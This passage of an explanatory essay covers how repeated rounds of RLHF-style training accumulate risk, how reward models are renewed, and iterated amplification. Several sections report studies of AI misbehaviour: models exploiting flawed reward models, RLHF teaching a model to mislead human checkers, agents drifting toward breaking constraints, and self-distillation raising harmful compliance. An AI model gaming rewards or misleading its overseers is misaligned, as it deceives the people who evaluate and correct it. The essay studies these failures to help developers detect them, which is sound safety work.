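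Training in rounds could still produce answers that the original model would almost never give. Each round samples from the latest policy, and training a neural network on one problem can change its answers to others. Solving easier problems might make the solution to a harder one likely enough to appear in a later round. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities.

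The answer affects how much developers can learn about later policies by testing the original reference. If training only amplifies existing behaviour, any exploit that will later become common is already present and could in principle be found by sampling, though this may take a great many samples. In the three-response example, a developer would need to sample about 30,000 responses from the original policy for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit once, yet after eight rounds it is the most common response.

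## Adding up the risk over many steps

The limits in the last two sections apply to one round at a time. Over several rounds, density ratios multiply, KL divergence from the original reference can grow with the square of the number of rounds, and the chance of a failure builds up even when every step looks safe.

### Repeated quantilizing

Suppose a developer applies a quantilizer with q = 1/16, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. No response can become more than 16 times as likely in one round, but the limit rises to 256 times after two rounds and 16⁵, or 1,048,576, times after five. After five rounds, the policy may therefore perform a harmful act every time, even if the act had a probability of one in a million under the original reference.

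This worst case occurs whenever the act has the highest score and the ranking never changes. The best sixteenth of the best sixteenth is the best 256th, so five rounds give the same policy as one quantilizer with fraction q⁵, which keeps about the best millionth. To hold the total ratio to 16 over five rounds, the developer must keep the best 57% in each round. If the ranking never changes, the result is the same as one quantilizer with q = 1/16, so splitting the step helps only if the developer learns something between rounds that corrects the ranking.

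Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, then apply best-of-n to the new model. By the same identity, best-of-n from a best-of-n policy is best-of-n² from the original, so a developer can keep n as low as 2 and avoid drawing thousands of samples per request. Twenty rounds with n = 2 amount to best-of-1,048,576. Because n is 2 in every round, a developer has to count the rounds to know how large the equivalent single step has become.

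When each round applies best-of-n to the previous round's policy, the effective KL penalty falls much faster than with a fixed reward, where i rounds lower it from β to β/i. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n solves a KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(n−1). When repeated responses are rare, the reward in that objective is the log of the share of the reference's responses that a response beats. Ranking responses against the new reference after each round multiplies differences in this reward by n. Five rounds with n = 16 therefore lower the effective penalty from 1/15 to about 1/1,000,000, compared with 1/75 for a fixed reward.

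Research on data privacy has a general version of the multiplication rule. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output, typically to a factor of e^ε. Changing k records can then change that probability by a factor of at most e^(kε), a standard fact that *Differentially-Private Clustering of Easy Instances* (2021) restates. The rule also extends to limits that hold only approximately, as limits enforced through training do. If each round can push an act's probability above its cap by one in a million, later rounds multiply the excess from earlier ones. With a ratio limit of 16 per round, the excess can reach 7 percentage points after five rounds.

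### KL divergence over several steps

The KL divergence from the original policy can grow faster than the sum of the divergences between successive rounds. Suppose a policy's scores follow a normal distribution, and each round raises the average by half a standard deviation without changing the width. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the square of the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. One round therefore gives a divergence of 0.125 nats, and ten rounds put the policy 12.5 nats from the original, compared with a sum of 1.25 nats for the individual rounds.

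| Rounds | Sum of the separate steps (nats) | KL from original (nats) | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5σ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1σ |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2σ |
| 10 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 5σ |
| 20 | 2.5 | 50 | 10σ |

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) proves that k steps of size ρ add up to at most k²ρ, and that shifts of a normal distribution reach this maximum. The proof requires a limit on a whole family of divergences at each step, which is stricter than a limit on KL alone.

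With only a KL limit, the total can be larger. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible total for two steps between normal distributions that may change in width as well as position. Two steps of 0.01 nats can total 0.043, slightly more than four times one step, and two steps of 1 nat can total 8.1. The worst case is a policy whose average stays the same while its behaviour becomes more varied with each step. Earlier work on safe reinforcement learning extended a safety guarantee from one step to several using a bound of about eight times one small step, about twice the new bound.

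No such bound holds for distributions in general. As described earlier, a budget of 1.84 nats allows the probability of an act to rise from one in a trillion to 7.6%. A second step with the same budget can raise it to about 86%. The two steps add up to less than 4 nats, but the final policy is more than 23 nats from the original.

Divergence accumulates this quickly only when the steps shift the policy in the same direction. If ten half-σ shifts affected ten unrelated features of the policy's behaviour, the total would be just 1.25 nats. A developer can therefore get evidence of whether the steps share a direction by comparing the sum of their divergences with the total divergence from the original policy. In the earlier example of an exploit that grows in small steps, the eight rounds summed to 0.83 nats, but the final policy was 6.9 nats from the original. The ratio is about eight, as it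 would be for eight equal shifts in one direction.

This comparison requires a separate record of the distance from the original reference, because training software usually reports divergence from the current reference, and that divergence returns to zero at every reset.

### Drift measured in language models

Distance from the original model is linked to lost ability as well as to exploits. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The further a trained model was from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task, the more of its old ability it had lost. A simple curve explained 71% of the variation in this loss, whether the training used reinforcement learning or supervised examples, and 96% in a small image classifier. The size of the change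 in parameters predicted the loss less consistently. These were single training runs, and they measured lost ability rather than safety, but the result suggests that measuring KL divergence can give a developer some warning of side effects without testing every old skill.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied safety directly, in training that had no reward. A model received a request with a short cue attached, such as "Excellent". Training taught the same model to respond the way it would have with the cue, even when the cue was absent. The updated model then became the teacher for the next update. The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the starting models handled safely.

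On 440 other harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 26% to 94% for a Phi-4 model of the same size. When the models learned from responses they had sampled without the cue, compliance with these requests reached 47% to 57%. Simulated users who praised the model's refusals raised Qwen3's compliance to as much as 64%, but a cue telling the model not to help did not cause the problem. Scores on mathematics and instruction following stayed intact, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the problem.

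The KL divergence from the initial model kept growing during training, mostly in the first few tokens of a response. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue shifts these tokens slightly and that repetition amplifies the shift, but they have not established the cause. They also reported results from the point in training when the models scored worst on safety validation tests. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the drift, but requests the researchers selected to cause it did. So repeated self-training is not always harmful, but a policy can drift a long way in small steps even without a flawed reward.

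### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose each step has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and failures are independent. The chance that every step is sound is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. To keep a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in 9,500 per step.

Gradual losses compound in the same way. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would pass most checks on a single generation, but would remove about 40% after 50 generations. This example is hypothetical and assumes that every generation loses the same proportion.

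Real losses may accelerate. The survey cites *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), which found that initially aligned agents moved towards unaligned behaviour as they gained experience of being rewarded for breaking their constraints. The survey describes this decline as slow up to a threshold and rapid after it. The exploit example follows a similar course. A developer who assumed that the exploit's probability would rise by the same amount each round as it did in the first would greatly underestimate it after the fifth.

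The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of failure, the total risk is at most 10%. It is about 9.5% if the failures are independent, and could be as low as 0.1% if the same hidden condition caused them all.

Independence matters much more for what happens after a failure. Suppose a test misses 1% of faults through random lapses, and the developer repeats it on each new policy. A fault that persists has a one-in-a-million chance of passing three tests. But if the test has a blind spot, repeating it does not help. Raters who don't know how long cooked rice keeps will approve the dangerous reply in every round, and training will make it more common each time. Extra rounds don't make the blind spot more likely, but they increase the harm it can cause. A majority vote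 among judges doesn't help either if they all share the blind spot.

### When smaller steps help

Taking smaller steps means taking more of them to cover the same distance, so the benefit depends on how quickly the loss per step shrinks. Suppose a policy must cover a distance D in steps of size s, and each step loses c·s^a, where c and a are constants. There are D/s steps, so

total loss = (D/s) · c·s^a = c·D·s^(a−1)

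The total risk shrinks with smaller steps only if a is greater than 1. The distance must add up along the path, as total variation distance does when the changes do not cancel.

The error in the policy improvement bound grows with the square of the step size (a = 2), so halving the size of each step halves the total error if the developer takes fresh measurements after each step. If each test has a fixed chance of missing a fault, whatever the step size (a = 0), halving the step size doubles the expected number of missed faults because there are twice as many steps to test.

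In the middle case, a = 1, step size makes no difference. The worst-case bound on harm works this way: a step with a total variation distance of 0.008 can add up to 0.8 percentage points of harm, and ten steps a tenth as long can together add the same amount. Over-optimisation of an unchanged reward does not depend on step size either, because a developer who solves each step exactly reaches the same policy in eight steps as in one.

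A real process has several kinds of loss at once. Suppose D = 1 and each step loses s² through outdated measurements and an average of 0.0001 through faults the test misses.

| Steps | Loss from outdated measurements | Loss from missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

The best choice is 100 steps, and taking 1,000 is as bad as taking 10. With a better test, smaller steps are best. If the loss from missed faults fell a hundredfold, the developer could take 1,000 steps and reduce the total loss to 0.002.

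### A total risk budget

A developer can set an acceptable total chance of error, δ, and give each test a share of it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to systems that improve themselves. A Gödel machine is a proposed program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical comparison between the new version and the current one. The probability that test k accepts a change that brings no improvement is at most α_k. The shares α_k add up to at most δ, so the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most δ.

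The proof adds up the probabilities, so the tests need not be independent. But each test must be valid given everything before it, so the data used to choose a candidate cannot also be used to confirm it.

A developer who plans K tests can give each one a share of δ/K, which is 0.05% for 100 tests and a δ of 5%. If the number of tests is unknown, the developer can give test k a share of δ/[k(k+1)]. These shares never add up to more than δ, but they shrink quickly, from 2.5% for the first test to 0.045% for the tenth. A test uses up its share even if the candidate is rejected, and the count must continue from where it left off if the process is restarted.

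The budget makes the tests miss some improvements. In simulated sequences of 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues compared it with a plain 5% limit on every test. The budget cut the proportion of sequences with a mistaken acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.2% or less. But it led to lower final scores in all four settings, and nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect rather than harmful ones. A test with up to 512 samples had a 29% chance of accepting one modest but real improvement at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance at the stricter level for the tenth test.

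Smaller steps require even more comparisons, because small improvements are harder to detect. For scores between 0 and 1, one formula in the same work gives about 1,800 comparisons for an 80% chance of confirming a gain of 0.1 at the 5% level. If the same improvement is made in ten steps of 0.01, with the 5% divided among them, each step requires about 255,000 comparisons, and the total is about 1,400 times as large. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a limit to how strong the evidence from a single test can be, a lifetime error budget makes the expected number of accepted changes finite, so improvement eventually stops.

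An error budget also doesn't protect against losses that the acceptance rule allows. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied rules that accept an update if it is better on one measure and not much worse on the others. In one simulation, each new version of a diagnostic program was 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Every update was well within the permitted margin of 5 points. But every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty lower both by 12.5. Drug regulators call this kind of decline bio-creep.

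A rule that compared each update only with the latest version allowed this decline. Feng and colleagues prevented it by requiring each update to pass against every version approved so far. Comparing updates only with the original was not enough, because a new version could lose all the progress made since the original and still pass. But in another simulation, where the versions improved at first and then alternately got worse and better, comparing updates only with the latest version gave the best average performance.

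Feng and colleagues call running out of error budget "alpha-death". They avoid it by limiting errors within a moving window of 15 time points, so that a test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window. This approach suits software that a hospital can replace if it performs badly, but it is less suitable where harms are irreversible, because it does not limit the lifetime risk.

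### A limit relative to the original reference

Because steps can accumulate so quickly, a developer who moves the reference may want to keep another restraint tied to the original. One option is the objective of He and colleagues, which penalises distance from both the original and the current policy. In the exploit example with β = 1, giving the original reference a weight of one third makes repeated rounds approach the third round's policy but not pass it. The true reward settles at 0.54, the highest in that table. However, finding the right weight or the right number of resets would require knowing the true reward.

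The developer can also cap the total KL divergence from the original policy. In the example of half-σ shifts, a cap of 2 nats stops the process after four rounds, with a gain of 2σ instead of the 5σ available after ten. Spreading the 2 nats over ten equal steps in the same direction allows only 0.02 nats per step, a tenth of the 0.2 nats that simple division would suggest. The developer still needs to measure the total directly, because limits on each step do not guarantee that the total stays under the cap for distributions in general.

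A hard limit on the density ratio gives stronger protection against rare harms, and a developer can impose one when the policy is in use. The system samples a response from the trained policy and computes its density ratio to the original reference. It returns the response if the ratio is at most 16. Otherwise, it returns the response with probability 16 divided by the ratio, and if the response is rejected, it samples a replacement from the original reference. No response can then be more than 17 times as likely as it was under the original reference, however many rounds of training came before.

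After five rounds of the exploit example, this rule cuts the exploit's probability from 12% to 0.16% and raises the average true reward from −0.40 to 0.82, which is higher than in any round without the limit. The good response needed to become only about eight times as likely, while the exploit had become more than a thousand times as likely without the limit.

The limit would restrict a good response as much as the exploit if both were equally rare under the original policy. It is also very strict for long responses, because the effects of many small wording changes on the density ratio multiply. When a policy is 10 nats from the original, a typical response has a density ratio of roughly 22,000, so the system would replace nearly everything the policy wrote, including harmless rewording.

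## Renewing the reward model between steps

In the three-response example, the true reward falls after round 3 because every round uses the same mistaken scores. A developer can instead collect new judgements of the policy's current outputs between rounds and use them to retrain the reward model.

### Why an old reward model fails

Labellers usually compare responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. Training then favours responses that this model rarely gave, so labellers have judged few like them.

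More comparisons of the old responses may not help the reward model judge the new policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited data, training finds the approximation that best fits the responses in the data, which is not the one that would best fit the new policy's responses.

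Suppose replies about rice improve up to 60 words and get worse beyond that, and a very simple reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. If the original chatbot writes replies of 20 to 50 words, the reward model will learn that longer is better, however many comparisons it is trained on. Training the chatbot with this reward model will then push replies well past 60 words. Comparisons between replies of around 100 words would teach the reward model that shorter is better.

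The reward model has the least training data on very good responses, which are the kind the policy learns to produce as it improves. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) shows that comparisons collected from newer models covered the highest-quality responses far better than the original data did.

### The loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out one round as follows:

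1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of requests.
2. Labellers pick the better response in each pair.
3. The developer trains a fresh reward model on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer decides what to use as the score, which can be the newest reward model or a combination of all of them.
5. The developer chooses a starting policy, which can be the initial policy, the latest one or a blend.
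6. Training optimises that policy against the new score, with a KL penalty, and the result supplies the responses for the next round.

According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the loop every week. Meta began its Llama 2 models with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes repeatedly updating preference data and reward models as normal in production.

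Anthropic's crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained this way to models trained on one fixed dataset. But their ratings did not match the reward models' predictions, so the reward models' scores still overstated the improvement.

### Correcting the exploit

After round 3 of the three-response example, the policy gives the exploit 1.4% of the time. Suppose labellers now discover it and the retrained reward model scores it −10, with the other scores unchanged. One more round with β = 1 cuts the exploit to about 3 in 10 million and raises the good response from 68% to 86%. The average true reward rises from 0.54 to 0.86, whereas with the old scores it would have fallen to 0.37. The step is 0.09 nats, about the same size as the step the old scores would have produced.

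Comparisons show only which response wins, so a reward model might not learn a score as low as −10. This matters little because a score of −2 would still cut the exploit to 0.09%.

Training makes the exploit more harmful but also easier to find, so it matters which policy writes the responses. For a 95% chance of seeing the exploit, a developer needs about 220 responses from the policy after round 3, compared with about 30,000 from the original policy. If labellers compare 1,000 pairs after every round, they have a 72% chance of seeing the exploit after round 1 and a more than 99% chance after round 2, when it is still only 0.33% of responses.

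Labellers must also recognise the exploit when they see it. If they can't, they still prefer it, the new reward model again scores it 2, and round 4 raises its frequency to 4.5%, the same as without new labels.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the loop. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their proxy reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The researchers ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They used only four for the simplest one, which used the latest data and reward model and restarted from the initial policy.

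The penalty strength was just 0.0001, so policies could move hundreds of nats from where they started. In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the initial policy kept a positive gold score even at these distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds for most methods. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every design choice the researchers tested.

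Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. The two distributions grew closer while the policy resembled the one that had supplied the latest comparisons, then drew apart at high KL divergence. This happened in every round, though fastest in the first, so even a renewed reward model is reliable only over a limited range of KL divergence.

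**Which comparisons to use.** Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than training on the latest 1,000 or on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds. It was visibly ahead by the second round, and its advantage was largest between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did only slightly better than the latest data, so pooling probably helped more by providing 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 than by mixing old and new ones. Pooling needs no extra labels, but training each reward model takes more compute as the number of rounds grows.

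**Which reward models to use.** Averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far did about as well as using the newest one alone. Averaging scores also dilutes the newest model's correction. If three old reward models score the exploit 2 and the newest scores it −10, the mean is −1, and the next round cuts the exploit only to 0.23%. Taking the lowest score keeps the full correction, but it would also keep any old model's mistaken low score for a good response. With larger reward models, of 160 million parameters, the average and lowest scores both improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

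Restarting from the initial policy in every round was the most robust choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its responses. Starting from a blend of the latest policy's parameters and those of the previous starting point gave steady improvement, more so with the larger reward models, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

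The formula for repeated resets suggests another reason why restarting helps. If each round continues from the last, moves the reference with it and reaches its exact solution, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( (r_1(y) + … + r_k(y)) / β )

Every old score stays in the sum. The exploit scored 2 in each of three rounds, for a total of 6, so a corrected score of −2 would take three more rounds to cancel it out. A policy that restarts from π_0 depends only on the newest score.

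Restarting also discards the useful changes. With β = 1, one round from the original policy gives the good response only 23% of the time. To reach 86% in a single run, the developer would have to lower β to 0.25 and rely on the newest reward model for the whole change. Wolf and colleagues likewise note that restarting limits what continued optimisation could gain. Their most robust procedure renews the reward model but keeps the policy's starting point and reference fixed, which is a point against moving the reference at all.

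The case against continuing from a trained policy is weaker than it looks, because the penalty was so weak that the policies had already over-optimised before the next round began. Wolf and colleagues themselves stress early stopping for anyone who continues this way. Their models were also very small. And because the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, the policies had no labelling errors to exploit.

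### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining can also go wrong when the labels are accurate. The policy determines which responses labellers see, so it influences what the next reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that ordinary training ignores this influence. A policy can then exploit an error in the reward model and produce data that reinforces the error.

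In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and giving it more capacity substantially improved the ordinary loop. The reward model in the length example is also too simple. Because it can learn only one rule about length, it will be right about either short replies or long ones, and new data can only change which of the two it gets right.

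Gauthier and colleagues also propose a correction that takes account of how a response's score is changing. For scores learned from individual ratings, its practical version adds a multiple of

newest score − previous score

to the reward, so training avoids responses that the reward model has just marked down. They tested a version for comparisons on a language model with 1 billion parameters. A judge preferred its answers to those from ordinary training 55% of the time, leaving out ties, and a version that could consult the simulated labeller directly won 63%. Almost half of the comparisons with the practical version were ties, so its advantage was small.

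### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama try to renew the reward model without any new labels. Their method gives each old comparison a weight:

weight = [ π_now(preferred) / π_old(preferred) ] · [ π_now(rejected) / π_old(rejected) ]

Comparisons between responses that the current policy often gives then count for more. With enough data, this makes the reward model as accurate on the current policy's responses as its design allows. But the bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight. Even if no response has become more than 16 times as likely, a weight can reach 256, and keeping the same guarantee would take about 65,000 times as many comparisons.

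Reweighting also can't make up for missing comparisons. After round 3, a comparison between the good response and the exploit would have a weight of about 930, but only one in 50,000 pairs sampled from the original policy contains both.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with a large reward model as the labeller. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, continued from the latest policy, and moved the KL reference to it. Over three seeds, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. To find the cause, they then tried parts of the method separately, with one seed each:

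| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Fresh optimizer and value estimates only | 60.0% |
| Moved KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The reweighting was very mild, because the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001 to reduce noise, which turns a weight of 930 into about 1.01. Single runs also vary, and ordinary PPO scored 64.4% in another of their experiments. The results are better evidence for moving the reference than for reweighting. They also show that continuing from the latest policy can work, at least with a much stronger penalty (0.05) than Wolf and colleagues used.

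### New responses, old judgements

Much current training generates new responses but does not update the reward model that scores them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. They trained separate models for chat and mathematics.

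| Source of responses | Chat win rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Initial model only | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Model updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Fresh responses made a large difference, and updating every ten steps was nearly as good as updating every step. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, so the judgements could not go out of date. For chat, the judge was a fixed reward model biased towards long answers, and the policy's responses grew longer as training exploited this bias. To deal with this, Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-corrected score to choose among saved versions of the policy. Training on chat alone also cut accuracy on the maths test from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss the chat scores did not show.

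Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, renewed both the policy and the reward model. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a simulated labeller built on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version restarted both models after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained them on all the data so far. Shorter intervals give better results, but each retraining takes a lot of computation. Another version updated both models slightly after every 64 comparisons.

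Their best version also chose which responses the labeller compared. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), ordinary sampling may never produce an excellent response to which the policy assigns a low probability, so nobody can judge it. Asghari and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each request, used 100 small networks to estimate the reward model's uncertainty, and sent the labeller the pair on which the networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the result of 200,000 comparisons of the initial policy's responses. The same simulated labeller was used to measure the win rates, so the experiment tests how quickly a policy learns that labeller's preferences, whatever they are.

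### The cost of labels

Each renewal needs new labels. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI model's judgement at less than one cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for a synthetic one, including the cost of generating the responses. By their estimate, a round of 1,000 comparisons would cost $1,300 with human labels and $10 to $20 with synthetic ones.

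Human labels also take time. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, each comparison cost only $0.10 to $0.70, but a team of fewer than 20 annotators labeled 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons take about half a week and 25,600 take about ten weeks.

Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic labels made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off or declined. Human data kept improving the models at larger budgets. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of three models, but it never caught up on summarisation. A language model judged all these results, but it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

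For repeated training, the kind of error in the labels may matter more than their price. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than synthetic ones. Pooling several rounds of comparisons averages out noise but not bias.

### Outputs that labellers cannot judge

People have biases too, and training a model on their feedback can make their mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. This training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. New human labels on such a model's outputs would be less reliable than the labels they replaced.

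Labellers don't have to catch an exploit every time. In the three-response example, suppose they always reject the exploit when they catch it, and prefer it to the good response 73% of the time when they miss it, as the old scores predict. If they catch it at least 32% of the time, it loses most of its comparisons with the good response. A retrained reward model then ranks it lower, and each round makes it rarer relative to the good response.

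Asghari and colleagues expect that, as AI systems improve, their responses will become too complex for people to compare without help. If labellers then catch the exploit less than 32% of the time, the reward model will again rank it first, and more labels of the same kind will only make that ranking more certain.

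## Using the current policy to build a stronger overseer

The current policy may help labellers catch exploits they would miss on their own. In the three-response example, raising the catch rate from 20% to 40% would take it past the 32% threshold, so the retrained reward model would rank the exploit below the good response. A person who consults many copies of the policy can often judge harder questions than the person or a single copy could alone. If those judgements are good enough to train a better policy, copies of that policy can help in the next round, so the overseer improves along with the policy.

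### Amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls the first half of this loop capability amplification. It builds a slower but more capable system, written A⁺, from many calls to a trusted policy A.

In one of Christiano's examples, a person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Suppose A is a quick question-answering system that can supply the relevant facts but can't combine them to answer this question. The person asks A how to measure solubility, and A replies that it is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

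A⁺ is too slow for everyday use. Christiano imagines a policy that runs in a second and an amplified version that takes up to a day. The second half of the loop, distillation, therefore trains a fast policy to reproduce what the slow system does. Iterated distillation and amplification repeats three steps:

1. A person and several copies of the current policy answer questions together.
2. Training produces a fast policy that gives similar answers in one go.
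3. The new policy replaces the old one, and the person starts again with better helpers.

Distillation saves a great deal of work. If each question splits into three simpler ones for ten levels, a single answer requires 59,049 answers at the lowest level. With distillation after each level, the person needs only three calls to the latest policy.

The amplified system can also act as a judge, with the person and the copies scoring responses that the policy writes. Random mistakes do less harm under scoring than under imitation. A policy that imitates an overseer who fails 1% of the time will also fail 1% of the time. But if scores lie between 0 and 1, the same failures change a response's average score by at most 0.01, so the policy still learns to avoid responses that are much worse than the alternatives.

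### Which policies the loop can reach

Suppose developers can train only policies from a certain class, such as networks with ten layers. A policy C in the class is reachable from A if A⁺, the amplified version of A, is at least as good as C. This means that the developers would be at least as happy with A⁺ as with C in any situation they expect to arise. C is also reachable from A if the class contains a policy B such that B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. The starting policy can even do nothing, since the first amplified system is then just a person working alone.

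An obstruction divides the class of policies into a weaker and a stronger group, where amplifying a policy from the weaker group never produces a system as good as any policy in the stronger group. If a policy can't be reached from the starting point, an obstruction must lie between them.

Christiano describes a simple case in which a person has memorised a function that assigns 0 or 1, with no pattern, to every string of bits, and can take in one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, no arrangement of helpers can find the function's value for a string of N + 1 bits.

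A more realistic obstruction might arise if helpers who have never seen calculus had to write a textbook on general relativity, with each working for only one day. None of them could learn the subject in that time, so the understanding would have to be spread across many helpers. Splitting up a task can also lose an ability that the policy already has. A translator who learned French from examples may be unable to explain how they translate, and a team in which nobody reads the whole sentence will translate it worse.

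*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives reasons to expect that splitting tasks will usually work anyway. Organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a policy are easier to organise than people because they all have the same training and no competing interests. The copies also don't have to work together efficiently, because even if ten do only 10% better than one, training still has something better to aim at.

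For example, a person might need to choose between two designs for a public transport system. Some copies of the current policy estimate costs, others forecast how many people will use each line, and others look for risks. The person then decides how much each consideration matters. Only these decisions specify what a good design is.

### AlphaGo Zero and the missing reward

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Its network takes a board position, assigns a probability to each move, and predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of a search that uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Training then teaches the network to predict the move the search chose. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. As the network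 improves, the search that uses it improves too.

The two processes differ in what corrects their errors. In Go, the rules determine what each move does and who has won. Even a game between two players who move at random has a winner, so the program gets accurate information from the start. A person who combines answers about transport policy has no equivalent source of accurate information. If the helpers' answers are wrong but consistent, the person may combine them into a confident, wrong conclusion, and training will then reproduce it. In the comments on the post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable.

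Christiano did not recommend AlphaGo Zero's search as a safe form of amplification in general, because searching hard for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would exploit any flaw in the goal. He hoped that letting a well-meaning policy think for longer would make it more capable without that risk.

Some current work still uses a reward from outside the loop, as in Go. *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes an AI agent that trained models to interpret images of the Earth, starting from six labelled image tiles. The agent used its best model to label 4,194 more tiles, trained a new model on all of them, and repeated this for eight generations. The score, which measures how well predicted areas overlap with the true ones, rose in every generation, from 56.7 to 61.9. The last model scored 9 points higher than the best one trained on the six tiles alone.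 A separate verifier, sealed off from the agent, scored the models to determine which became the next teacher, so the agent's labels could be wrong without affecting the selection.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could work without such a reward during training. They chose five artificial tasks with known answers but used the answers only to measure the results.

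In one task, the learner gets a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after a number of shuffles. To find its position after 13 shuffles, the overseer asks where it is after 6, then where an item starting there would be after 6 more, and then looks up the effect of one last shuffle. The other tasks involve shortest routes through a network of 64 points, chains of variable assignments, sums over patterns, and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to.

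Four processes ran at once:

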